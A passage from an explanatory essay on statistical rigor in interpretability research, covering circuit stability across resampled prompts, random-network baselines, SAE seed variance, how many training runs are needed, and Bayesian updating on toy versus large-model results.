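The perfect overlap for GPT-2 Small on verb agreement is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit had only one connection. Without that result, the average overlap for resampled prompts falls to 0.50. On the "Mary" task, the Llama circuits from resampled prompts usually failed to reproduce the model's output, so some of the instability may come from searches that never found a good circuit. Failed searches can't explain all of it, because on the year task the overlap changed a lot while the mismatch with the model's output barely changed.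 Circuits can also be stable but inaccurate. The Llama circuits for verb agreement overlapped fairly well, but their output differed from the model's on about three-quarters of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Their evidence depends heavily on the "Mary" task, because the one-connection circuit makes verb agreement a poor comparison. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a different search method, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. For circuits that copy a repeated sequence, the average overlap between repeated searches fell from 0.795 in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.385 in a 1.4-billion-parameter one, though it did not fall steadily across the sizes in between.

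Changing the settings on the same data could alter a circuit even more. In one comparison, on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues combined scores across prompts by median instead of sum, and replaced values with those from the altered prompt instead of an average. The original circuit had 28 connections, the new one had 10, and they shared three, so J = 3/35 = 0.086. Both circuits had a mismatch of about 20%, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either.

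J is so low partly because the two circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten connections of the smaller one, J would have been only 10/28 = 0.36. The sensitivity also depends on the case, since the same two changes left the circuit unchanged in GPT-2 Small on the "Mary" task.

These results cover three tasks with simple rules and one family of search methods. Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages scores and applies a cut-off faces the same problem, and the Pythia results are consistent with this. Méloux and colleagues also tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Failing this test would be a useful warning sign, but GPT-2 Small's one-connection circuit passes easily, and a circuit with a dependable core could fail.

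### A stable core with a changing fringe

The Jaccard index gives every connection the same weight. Suppose two circuits have 20 connections each and share 12, which account for nearly all of each circuit's effect. The circuits would behave almost identically, but their index would be 12/28 = 0.43. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a shared core like this one.

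The index also doesn't count the connections that both searches leave out. When the team varied many settings at once to produce 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 Small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections ever appeared, so over 98% were absent from every circuit. The circuits differed in which of the 464 they included, and only a handful of those connections appeared in more than 80% of circuits.

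Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections do different things. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models using prompts built from rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture, and repeated each search three times with new prompts. Circuits from different searches often looked different, especially in the largest model. But when they tested a circuit on prompts from another search with the same kind of words, its accuracy was on average within 2% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

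Connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt were enough to nearly match the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Connections that appeared for all five kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. A plausible reason is that the larger model has several routes for the same information, and each search keeps some of them and prunes the others. Keeping only the connections that every search finds would then remove routes that the computation needs.

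The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed that six of these networks used separate components for the two rules. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. This makes the Pythia result more convincing, although the tests could have missed very small differences or differences inside a single component.

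*CIRCUS* (2026) repeated a circuit analysis under 25 combinations of settings. Only 2.5% of the connections appeared under all 25, but their average influence was about 70 times that of connections that appeared under just one. Connections that appeared under only some settings still carried 45% of the total influence. A connection's stability correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of removing it.

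Differences between circuits found from different samples matter little for some purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to make a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model less toxic or less inclined to flatter. Circuits from two samples of examples had overlaps of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for flattery. The steering vectors built from them were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. A researcher could therefore tolerate this variation when steering the model, but not when trying to identify the exact connections in a circuit.

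### What more data can and cannot fix

Some of the variation is ordinary sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. With more examples, each connection's average score varies less, so fewer connections cross the cut-off by chance.

A better approximation can also help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out a flaw in how EAP-IG averages slopes. Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 1 between the altered prompt and the original. It gains 0.1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 10, and 0.9 in the second half, where the slope is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the whole change by the average slope and gets 1 × 5.5 = 5.5. The paper's method multiplies each part of the change by its own slope and gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which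 is what the connection contributed along the path.

They compared the two methods on four datasets of 1,000 prompts for each task, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from the new method overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, sometimes considerably more, and reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured with EAP-IG therefore comes from the approximation rather than the model.

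Other apparent instability comes from how researchers score a circuit. Wu and colleagues divide the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's and measure how far the result is from 1. Like the recovery score for activation patching, this ratio is misleading when the denominator is close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 and the error is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. For one verb-agreement prompt, the error reached about 80. The worst errors usually came from prompts where the full model's output had barely changed, so they are weak evidence about the circuit.

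Adding prompts doesn't help when the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts in the dataset. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over both groups blends their circuits, and a larger dataset with the same mixture only gives a more precise estimate of that blend.

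This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts, but the two teams measured different things, which may explain the difference. Averaging over a whole dataset can give a similar mix of circuits each time, even if individual prompts use different ones. Low overlap between sentence patterns also doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms for them, as the Pythia experiments show. Testing each circuit on the other patterns would give stronger evidence. In one such test, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

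Researchers can also disagree because they define the intervention differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in an experiment that removes parts of a network:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to intervene on components, on single connections or on whole paths
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
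- whether to destroy the model's answer or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The result of replacing a component's output can depend on the value substituted. Setting the output to zero deletes everything the component was passing on, including general information about grammar, while using its average over similar prompts deletes only what varies between them. A component that helps to recognise an English sentence might therefore look essential when its output is set to zero and irrelevant when its output is averaged. Both results can be right, and adding more prompts won't bring them closer together.

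Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of another of these choices. They took the connections that appeared for all five kinds of prompt and tested them in two ways. In the strict test, only those connections carried information from the original prompt. In the looser test, if a component had at least one selected connection, all its outgoing connections carried that information. Accuracy was higher in the looser test, by 22 percentage points for the smallest model and 85 points for the largest. Two papers could therefore appear to contradict each other about the same circuit because they used different tests.

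The strength of the intervention also matters. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 Small's representation of the prompt, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the circuit they found changed with the strength. Small and large disturbances may travel through different parts of the network. The researchers recommend reporting results over a range of strengths, which shows the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

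### Plausible structure in random networks

Repeated runs can also agree on something misleading. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 positive results.

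In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They collect cases in which probes, SAEs, circuit searches and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any explanation that describes learned computation must be wrong. They think statistical corrections alone won't solve the problem, because many explanations can fit the same network equally well.

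Unlike the dead salmon, which didn't respond to photographs, a random network responds to its input. It scrambles the words of a film review in a consistent way, so its activations differ between "wonderful" and "terrible", and a probe can learn to use that difference. The information the probe finds is real, but it came from the review, and the network did nothing useful with it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with SAEs. They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers tested whether the explanation could be used to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about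 as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

The features themselves differed, though. Those from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The explanation score didn't reflect this difference, because "responds to the word *the*" can be an accurate explanation.

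Random networks can therefore serve as a baseline. Méloux and colleagues make several copies of a network with random weights, apply the same method to each, and compare the scores with the trained network's:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are barely enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. If none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

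They tried this on three probing experiments, with 20 random copies in each. The first tested whether BERT, an older language model, represents the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, which researchers might ordinarily report as a success, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers still gave a significant result when compared with random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with a simple baseline.

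For the third, the team used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. For the baseline, they randomised the layers but kept the trained word representations, which already contained some geographical information. The trained model's final layers still did clearly better than the random ones. The baseline therefore ruled out some findings but not others.

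BERT may still be sensitive to sentiment despite failing this test. The experiment averaged the activations over each review, and a rough count of positive and negative words may be enough to do well on such a task, which would leave the trained network little room to do better. BERT's advantage also grew in the later layers, though it never became significant.

The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained word representations tests what the layers add, while randomising everything tests the whole model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method for finding features in individual dimensions of a model's activations, and tests it on fully random versions of three models. Of 175 features, the method found none in the random Qwen and Gemma models but 11 in the random Mistral model. This is a good result for the method, but the paper used only one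 random copy of each model, so it couldn't measure how much the count varies between copies.

### How reasonable choices add up to false positives

The salmon study involved many tests within one analysis. Researchers can create the same problem by trying many analyses, even if they report only one. Miller and colleagues list options for six choices, which give 384 combinations. Some make no sense or take too much compute, but researchers also have to choose the prompts, the layer, the cut-off and the measure of success. Lan and colleagues note that switching from a model's raw scores to its probabilities can change which components rank as most important. If the analysis uses SAE features, the choice of SAE matters too, because retraining one with another seed changes some of its features.

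Suppose there is no real effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing one anyway. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* analyses does so is

1 − 0.95^*k*

If there is no real effect and each analysis is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent analyses, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Analyses of the same model and prompts aren't independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but still above 5%.

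An honest researcher may try one cut-off, get a circuit that makes no sense, suspect a poor setting and try another. Each decision is reasonable, but the researcher stops when the result looks convincing, and would have made different decisions if the data had come out differently. Méloux and colleagues recount a well-known example of the effect of such choices in neuroscience, where several research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and got different results.

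Selection also exaggerates real effects. If ten analyses estimate the same quantity with independent errors of the same size, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A circuit that a researcher chose because it scored best will therefore tend to score worse on new prompts.

One remedy is to choose the analysis in advance. Another is to run all the reasonable versions and report the spread, as *CIRCUS* does. A random-network baseline helps only if the researcher repeats the selection on each random network. Someone who probes twelve layers and reports the best one should compare it with the best of twelve layers in each random network. Comparing it with the same layer would give the trained network twelve chances to do well and each random network only one.

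## How many seeds and runs it takes to separate signal from noise

Choosing an analysis in advance prevents researchers from trying many and reporting the one with the luckiest result, but even one fixed analysis can give a different answer each time they run it. Repeating it shows how much the answer varies by chance. The kind of variation they measure depends on which steps of the experiment they repeat.

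### What to repeat

At least four steps in a typical experiment can involve chance: training the model, training an analysis tool such as an SAE, sampling the prompts, and sampling the model's output.

| Step repeated | What the spread in results shows | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the outputs | How much one model's answers to the same prompt vary | Model, tool and prompts |
| Drawing the prompts | How much the result depends on these particular prompts | Model and tool |
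| Training the analysis tool | How much the result depends on an accident of the tool's training | Model |
| Training the model | Whether a sibling network would give the same result | Design and training recipe |

Repeating one step of an experiment many times doesn't make up for running another only once. Suppose a model answers half of 1,000 prompts correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would probably give a result within a few points of 50%. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.16 points. But if retraining with a new seed typically changes accuracy by 3 points, a retrained model could easily score 46% or 54%. The 100,000 answers don't measure that variation because they all come from one trained model.

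Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MultiBERTs* that an experiment on one trained model supports claims only about that model, not about the procedure that produced it. To let others study the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. The original BERT did better than all 25 on one benchmark and worse than them on a reading-comprehension test. Its training had differed slightly, so chance may not fully explain these gaps, but anyone who tested only the original would have misjudged how well such models usually do.

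A seed can also control less than readers assume. Most deep-learning studies vary only the starting weights, and *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that starting weights cause a small part of the variation in scores. Changing how examples are split between the training and test sets caused much more. The paper recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible. A result from "ten seeds" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state what the seed changed.

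### Standard error and the number of runs

If *n* independent runs give results with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of their average is

standard error = *s* / √*n*

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ from one another, and it doesn't shrink as researchers add runs. The standard error measures how far the average of *n* runs is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

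For example, five seeds might give scores of 60, 64, 65, 66 and 70. The average is 65, the standard deviation *s* is about 3.6, and the standard error is 3.6/√5, or about 1.6. In large samples, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. With five runs it extends about 2.8, because *s* is a rough estimate, so the interval goes from about 60.5 to 69.5.

To plan a comparison between two methods, researchers also have to decide how small a difference they need to detect. The smallest effect of interest, written δ, is the smallest effect that would justify continuing with a method. Statistics can't supply this number. A tool that takes a week of computing might have to find hidden behaviours 10 percentage points more often than simple questioning does, while 2 points might be enough for a tool that costs almost nothing to run. Once researchers have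 chosen δ, a rule of thumb for two independent groups is

runs per group ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of single runs within each group.

The 16 comes from testing at the usual 5% level with 80% power, which means that if the true difference is δ, the test will detect it 80% of the time. This requires δ to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power). That standard error is σ√(2/*n*), since both averages are uncertain, and so

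δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

If single runs have a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points and the smallest difference of interest is also 4 points, each group needs 16 runs. For a difference of 2 points, each group needs 64. If the number of runs per group is fixed at *n*, the same rule gives the smallest difference they can detect, which is about 4σ/√*n*.

The spread varies a lot between settings, so researchers need to measure it in their own. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained each of three image-recognition networks 50 times on each of three datasets. The standard deviation of the final accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points. To detect a difference of half a point, the rule gives about 30 runs per group at the larger spread and about one at the smaller. One run can't be enough, because it gives no estimate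 of the spread. The rule assumes that σ is already known, so it underestimates how many runs are needed when its answer is only a few.

Researchers can often save runs by pairing them. If they apply two interpretability methods to the same trained networks, a network that is unusually easy to read will raise both scores, and most of that advantage cancels when they subtract one score from the other. The rule for paired runs is

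number of pairs ≈ 8(*s*_d/δ)²

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose each method's scores vary by 10 points across networks, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, and δ is 5. Two separate groups would need 64 networks each. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so the rule gives 6.4 networks, which in practice means at least seven and preferably a few more.

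Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing whenever both versions can start from the same pretrained model, for example when testing the effect of removing attention heads. Their method for calculating uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples the seeds and separately resamples the test examples, much as Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts. The spread of the resulting differences reflects the limited number of both training runs and test examples.

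### Why very few runs need extra caution

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared an algorithm with itself on the task of making a simulated robot run, using two sets of five seeds. One set seemed better, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual 5% threshold. Such false positives should occur 5% of the time, but a bootstrap test produced them about 10% of the time when Colas and colleagues repeatedly split one algorithm's runs into two groups of five. They advise against using that test with fewer than 20 runs. Welch's t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation *s*, came closer to the intended 5%.

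With too few runs, a test can also miss a real difference. In another comparison, two algorithms averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points over five seeds, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not statistically significant. Colas and colleagues calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five seeds, and a 19% chance with ten. (The rule above gives about 12 seeds because it also allows for a difference in the opposite direction.) They ran ten, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

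That calculation used the difference in the first five runs as the effect to detect. This is risky because early differences that are selected for looking promising tend to overstate the true effect. Planning around the smallest effect of interest avoids this problem.

Researchers still need an estimate of the spread, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate it. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is about 6% below the true value on average, but it can easily be 40% below. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an error of that size made an experiment that needed 17 runs per group seem to need only 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten. Twenty runs would take less than half an hour for a toy network like Ootani's, but they are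 infeasible for anyone pretraining a large language model.

Estimates from a few runs are just as uncertain when each run either succeeds or fails. Suppose a circuit appears in all five networks that a researcher trains. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of five successes in five runs is *p*⁵, which is at least 2.5% when *p* is at least about 48%. The 95% interval for the success rate therefore extends from about 48% to 100%.

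| Runs, all successful | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

Finding a circuit in five out of five trained networks is good evidence that it isn't a rare accident, but weak evidence that it nearly always appears. Even if one network in five lacked the circuit, a researcher who trained five would have a 33% chance of finding it in all of them.

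Huang tested whether information from the training logs could partly replace extra runs. Some of the variation in final accuracy is visible early in training, so Huang adjusted for each run's error a third of the way through. With 50 runs per network, this narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest improvement was equivalent to only about 20% more runs. With ten runs, when researchers most needed a narrower interval, the adjustment widened it in all nine comparisons because there were too few runs to estimate the adjustment well.

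### Ten seeds of one construction

More seeds help little if most of the variation comes from how researchers build the test model. In the Model Organism Lottery, for instance, training recipes made much more difference than data order did. If researchers build models in *m* ways (*m* constructions) and train each with *n* seeds, then

variance of the mean = construction variance/*m* + seed variance/(*m* × *n*)

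A variance is the square of a standard deviation, and the square root of the result is the standard error. Adding seeds per construction shrinks only the second term.

Suppose a tool's score has a standard deviation of 15 points between constructions and 4 points between seeds of the same construction. With ten seeds of one construction, the variance of the mean score is 15²/1 + 4²/10 = 226.6, so the standard error is 15.1 points. Five constructions with two seeds each also take ten trained models, but the variance falls to 15²/5 + 4²/10 = 46.6 and the standard error to 6.8 points.

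| Constructions | Seeds each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.9 |

A researcher who trained ten seeds of one construction and treated them as ten independent tests would calculate a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3 points. That is a fair estimate of the uncertainty for this construction, but it is less than a tenth of the uncertainty about how the tool performs on model organisms in general. Testing one trained model on a thousand prompts similarly understates the uncertainty about how the tool performs on other models.

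Even with the runs spread across five constructions, a standard error of 6.8 points would give a 95% interval extending about 19 points either side of the average, because five is a small sample. The formula also assumes that the constructions are a random sample of those that matter. Researchers usually choose familiar recipes, and close results from five similar recipes may not predict the result from a sixth.

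One seed per construction gives the smallest error in the table, but it leaves no way to tell how much of the spread comes from seeds. Two seeds each are enough for a rough estimate. A new construction may also need tuning before researchers can use it, which makes it more expensive than another seed. If setting up a construction costs *C* and each run costs *c*, the most efficient number of seeds per construction is

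*n* = √(*C*/*c*) × (seed standard deviation / construction standard deviation)

In the invented case, even if setting up a construction cost ten times as much as a run, this would give 3.2 × 4/15, or about 0.8 seeds per construction. Researchers would do best to train each construction once and spend the rest of the budget on new ones. If seeds varied more than constructions, each construction would need several seeds.

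### How much changes between SAE seeds

Researchers can measure the variation that comes from the SAE alone by training it many times on one unchanged language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized overall similarity.

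An SAE uses one direction to detect each feature and another to write it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in an SAE trained with a different seed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared for SAEs with about 33,000 features on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

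Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing matches, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still matched nothing in the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Failing to find a feature in one SAE is therefore little reason to conclude that the language model lacks it.

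The 30% figure depends on the SAE and how long it is trained. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. They add that if two SAE designs differ by less than different seeds of the same design do, researchers can't confidently attribute the difference to the design. Few published comparisons have checked this carefully.

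Even when overlap is low, the unmatched features are not necessarily random. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

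A few seeds could not have separated these groups so clearly. A feature that reappears in all of five other SAEs could have a true reappearance rate as low as 48%, as with the circuit found in five networks. If it reappears in all of 95 others, the same calculation puts the rate above 96%.

Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The automatically written descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern the form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable features.

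Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the region of activation space they covered did. SAEs trained with different seeds may be dividing the same small set of dimensions along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but a feature learned from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE.

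This shows that shared dimensions are enough to make features unstable, but not that they explain every unstable feature in GPT-2. It also means that one claim can replicate across seeds when another does not. Researchers who want to name a single feature need to know whether it reappears, but a claim about the whole region may hold even when its individual features change.

With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share dropped sharply. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal the problem that description scores missed in Heap and colleagues' work.

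Agreement between runs is good evidence only if the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in a widely used collection for Google's Gemma models had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team find matching features across layers. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) similarly attributes the reported stability of one SAE design to the runs' shared starting points. The paper's method, which ties each feature's detecting direction to its writing direction, made SAEs with different seeds more alike in tests on Gemma 2 2B.

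### What ten pretraining runs show

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measures the variation that comes from training the language model itself. It adds nine training runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run has its own starting weights and data order.

Training was mostly stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, and probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech, improved at about the same stage of training in every seed. This is encouraging for researchers who have only one model and study average scores or the timing of broad changes.

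The individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agreed on about 62.5%. Models trained from two different seeds can therefore have nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right, and an explanation of why one model answers a particular question may not apply to the other.

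Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers. Their training error spiked and their accuracy dropped, which didn't happen in any other run. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, so the experiment shows that such runs occur but gives only a vague idea of how often. Statistics of the weights showed the two runs diverging well before their accuracy fell. But predicting final performance reliably took about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computing.

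### When runs fall into two groups

The formulas above summarise runs by an average and a spread, which works well if most results lie near the average. Suppose six of ten networks learn a task and score 95%, while the other four fail and score 5%. The average is 59%, with a standard error of about 15 points, but no network scored near 59%. A more informative summary is that six of the ten succeeded (a 95% interval of 26% to 88% for the success rate) and that the successful ones scored 95%.

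Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found groups like these in small networks that learned to add. They used hundreds of seeds, training the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump and might have concluded that the ability required a particular size.

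Zhao and colleagues had counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, which can make a small improvement look large. The two groups remained when they used a continuous measure of error instead, so the scoring rule did not create them.

They also found that training runs of a language model fell into two groups. Pretraining one from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomized the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data was questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they could not answer in the right format. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 models scored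 around 25% or higher.

When some runs succeed and others fail, a method can raise the average score by succeeding more often or by scoring higher when it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues therefore analyse the success rate separately from the average score of the successful runs. Comparing methods using one run each is especially unreliable. If two identical methods each succeed half the time, one will succeed and the other fail in half of these comparisons.

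The groups can also differ in how they work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who average over seeds treat whatever is specific to a seed as noise. That is reasonable for estimating typical accuracy, but in interpretability the differences between seeds may be the finding. The Clock and Pizza networks described earlier scored 0.85 and 0.17 on a test that distinguishes their algorithms. Their average, 0.51, would describe neither network and might suggest a mixed algorithm that nobody had observed.

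Plotting every run is the simplest way to notice separate groups, but it only works with enough runs for each group to appear. If 20% of networks belong to the smaller group, five runs will miss it 33% of the time and ten runs 11% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it requires fourteen runs.

### When only one run is affordable

Researchers with only one trained model can still make well-supported claims about it. They can draw new prompts, retrain the analysis tool and try other reasonable settings. These checks often take little compute and can reveal a lot of instability, as happened when researchers resampled the data used to find circuits. They can also use the model as its own control by comparing its behaviour with and without an intervention. Their claims should cover only that model, not its whole family.

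Checkpoints saved late in training can give a rough idea of how noisy a measurement is. Heineman and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with ten sets of starting weights and with ten data orders, and compared the spread in benchmark scores with the spread across the final checkpoints of a single run. The checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Someone with one training run can therefore use its last few checkpoints to identify which benchmarks are too noisy to trust.

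This shortcut works less well for mechanisms. If a model learned the Pizza algorithm, its last 30 checkpoints would probably all contain it, so researchers couldn't use them to estimate how often other seeds learn the Clock. The two spreads are also not necessarily equal, even though they are closely related, so researchers shouldn't put the checkpoint spread directly into the formula for the number of runs.

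Smaller models from the same family can show how much variation to expect. If a measurement varies by 10 points across ten small Pythia models, a 3-point difference between two single large models is weak evidence, while a 40-point difference is harder to attribute to chance. This assumes the spread is similar at both sizes, which may not be true. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B split into two groups on a mixture containing 10% questions, but all 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored near or above the guessing level.

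Another option that takes little compute is to reset part of a model and train it further, as Zhao and colleagues did. This can show that an ability or circuit depends on chance. If the result changes when only the last layers are reset, the data and the design don't determine it. A stable result is harder to interpret. All the copies start from the same earlier layers, so they may agree because of something that happened in the one original training run.

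## How much to update on a clean small result and an unclear large one

Even with enough runs to be almost certain that a method works on a toy network, researchers still have to combine that result with a noisier one from a large model. To weigh both on the same scale, a researcher can ask how much more probable each one was if the method works in large models than if it doesn't. This is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a belief:

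posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and 75% gives odds of 3. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) considers explicit numbers overkill for most decisions. He finds the Bayesian approach useful because it reminds him to ask which hypothesis made an observation more likely, not just whether his favourite hypothesis predicted it. Still, an invented example with numbers shows how large the updates should be, which is hard to judge by intuition.

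### A worked case

Suppose a researcher has a new method for finding hidden behaviours. Hypothesis H is that the method raises the success rate of audits on large models by 10 percentage points, and the alternative is that it adds nothing. The researcher starts with even odds between the two.

The first test uses toy networks. If H is true, the method would almost certainly work there too, so the researcher gives success a probability of 0.95. But toy networks are easy to read, so the researcher gives success a probability of 0.6 even for a method that adds nothing in large models. The method passes the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises the probability of H from 50% to 61%.

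The second test uses a large model and finds a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 6. If the errors follow a normal curve, the likelihood of the result under each hypothesis is proportional to

exp(−(result − prediction)² / (2 × standard error²))

H predicted 10 points, one standard error from the result, which gives 0.61. The alternative predicted 0, two-thirds of a standard error away, which gives 0.80. The ratio is 0.61/0.80, or about 0.76. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 1.2, so after one clean success and one unclear result, H ends at about 55%, only slightly higher than it started.

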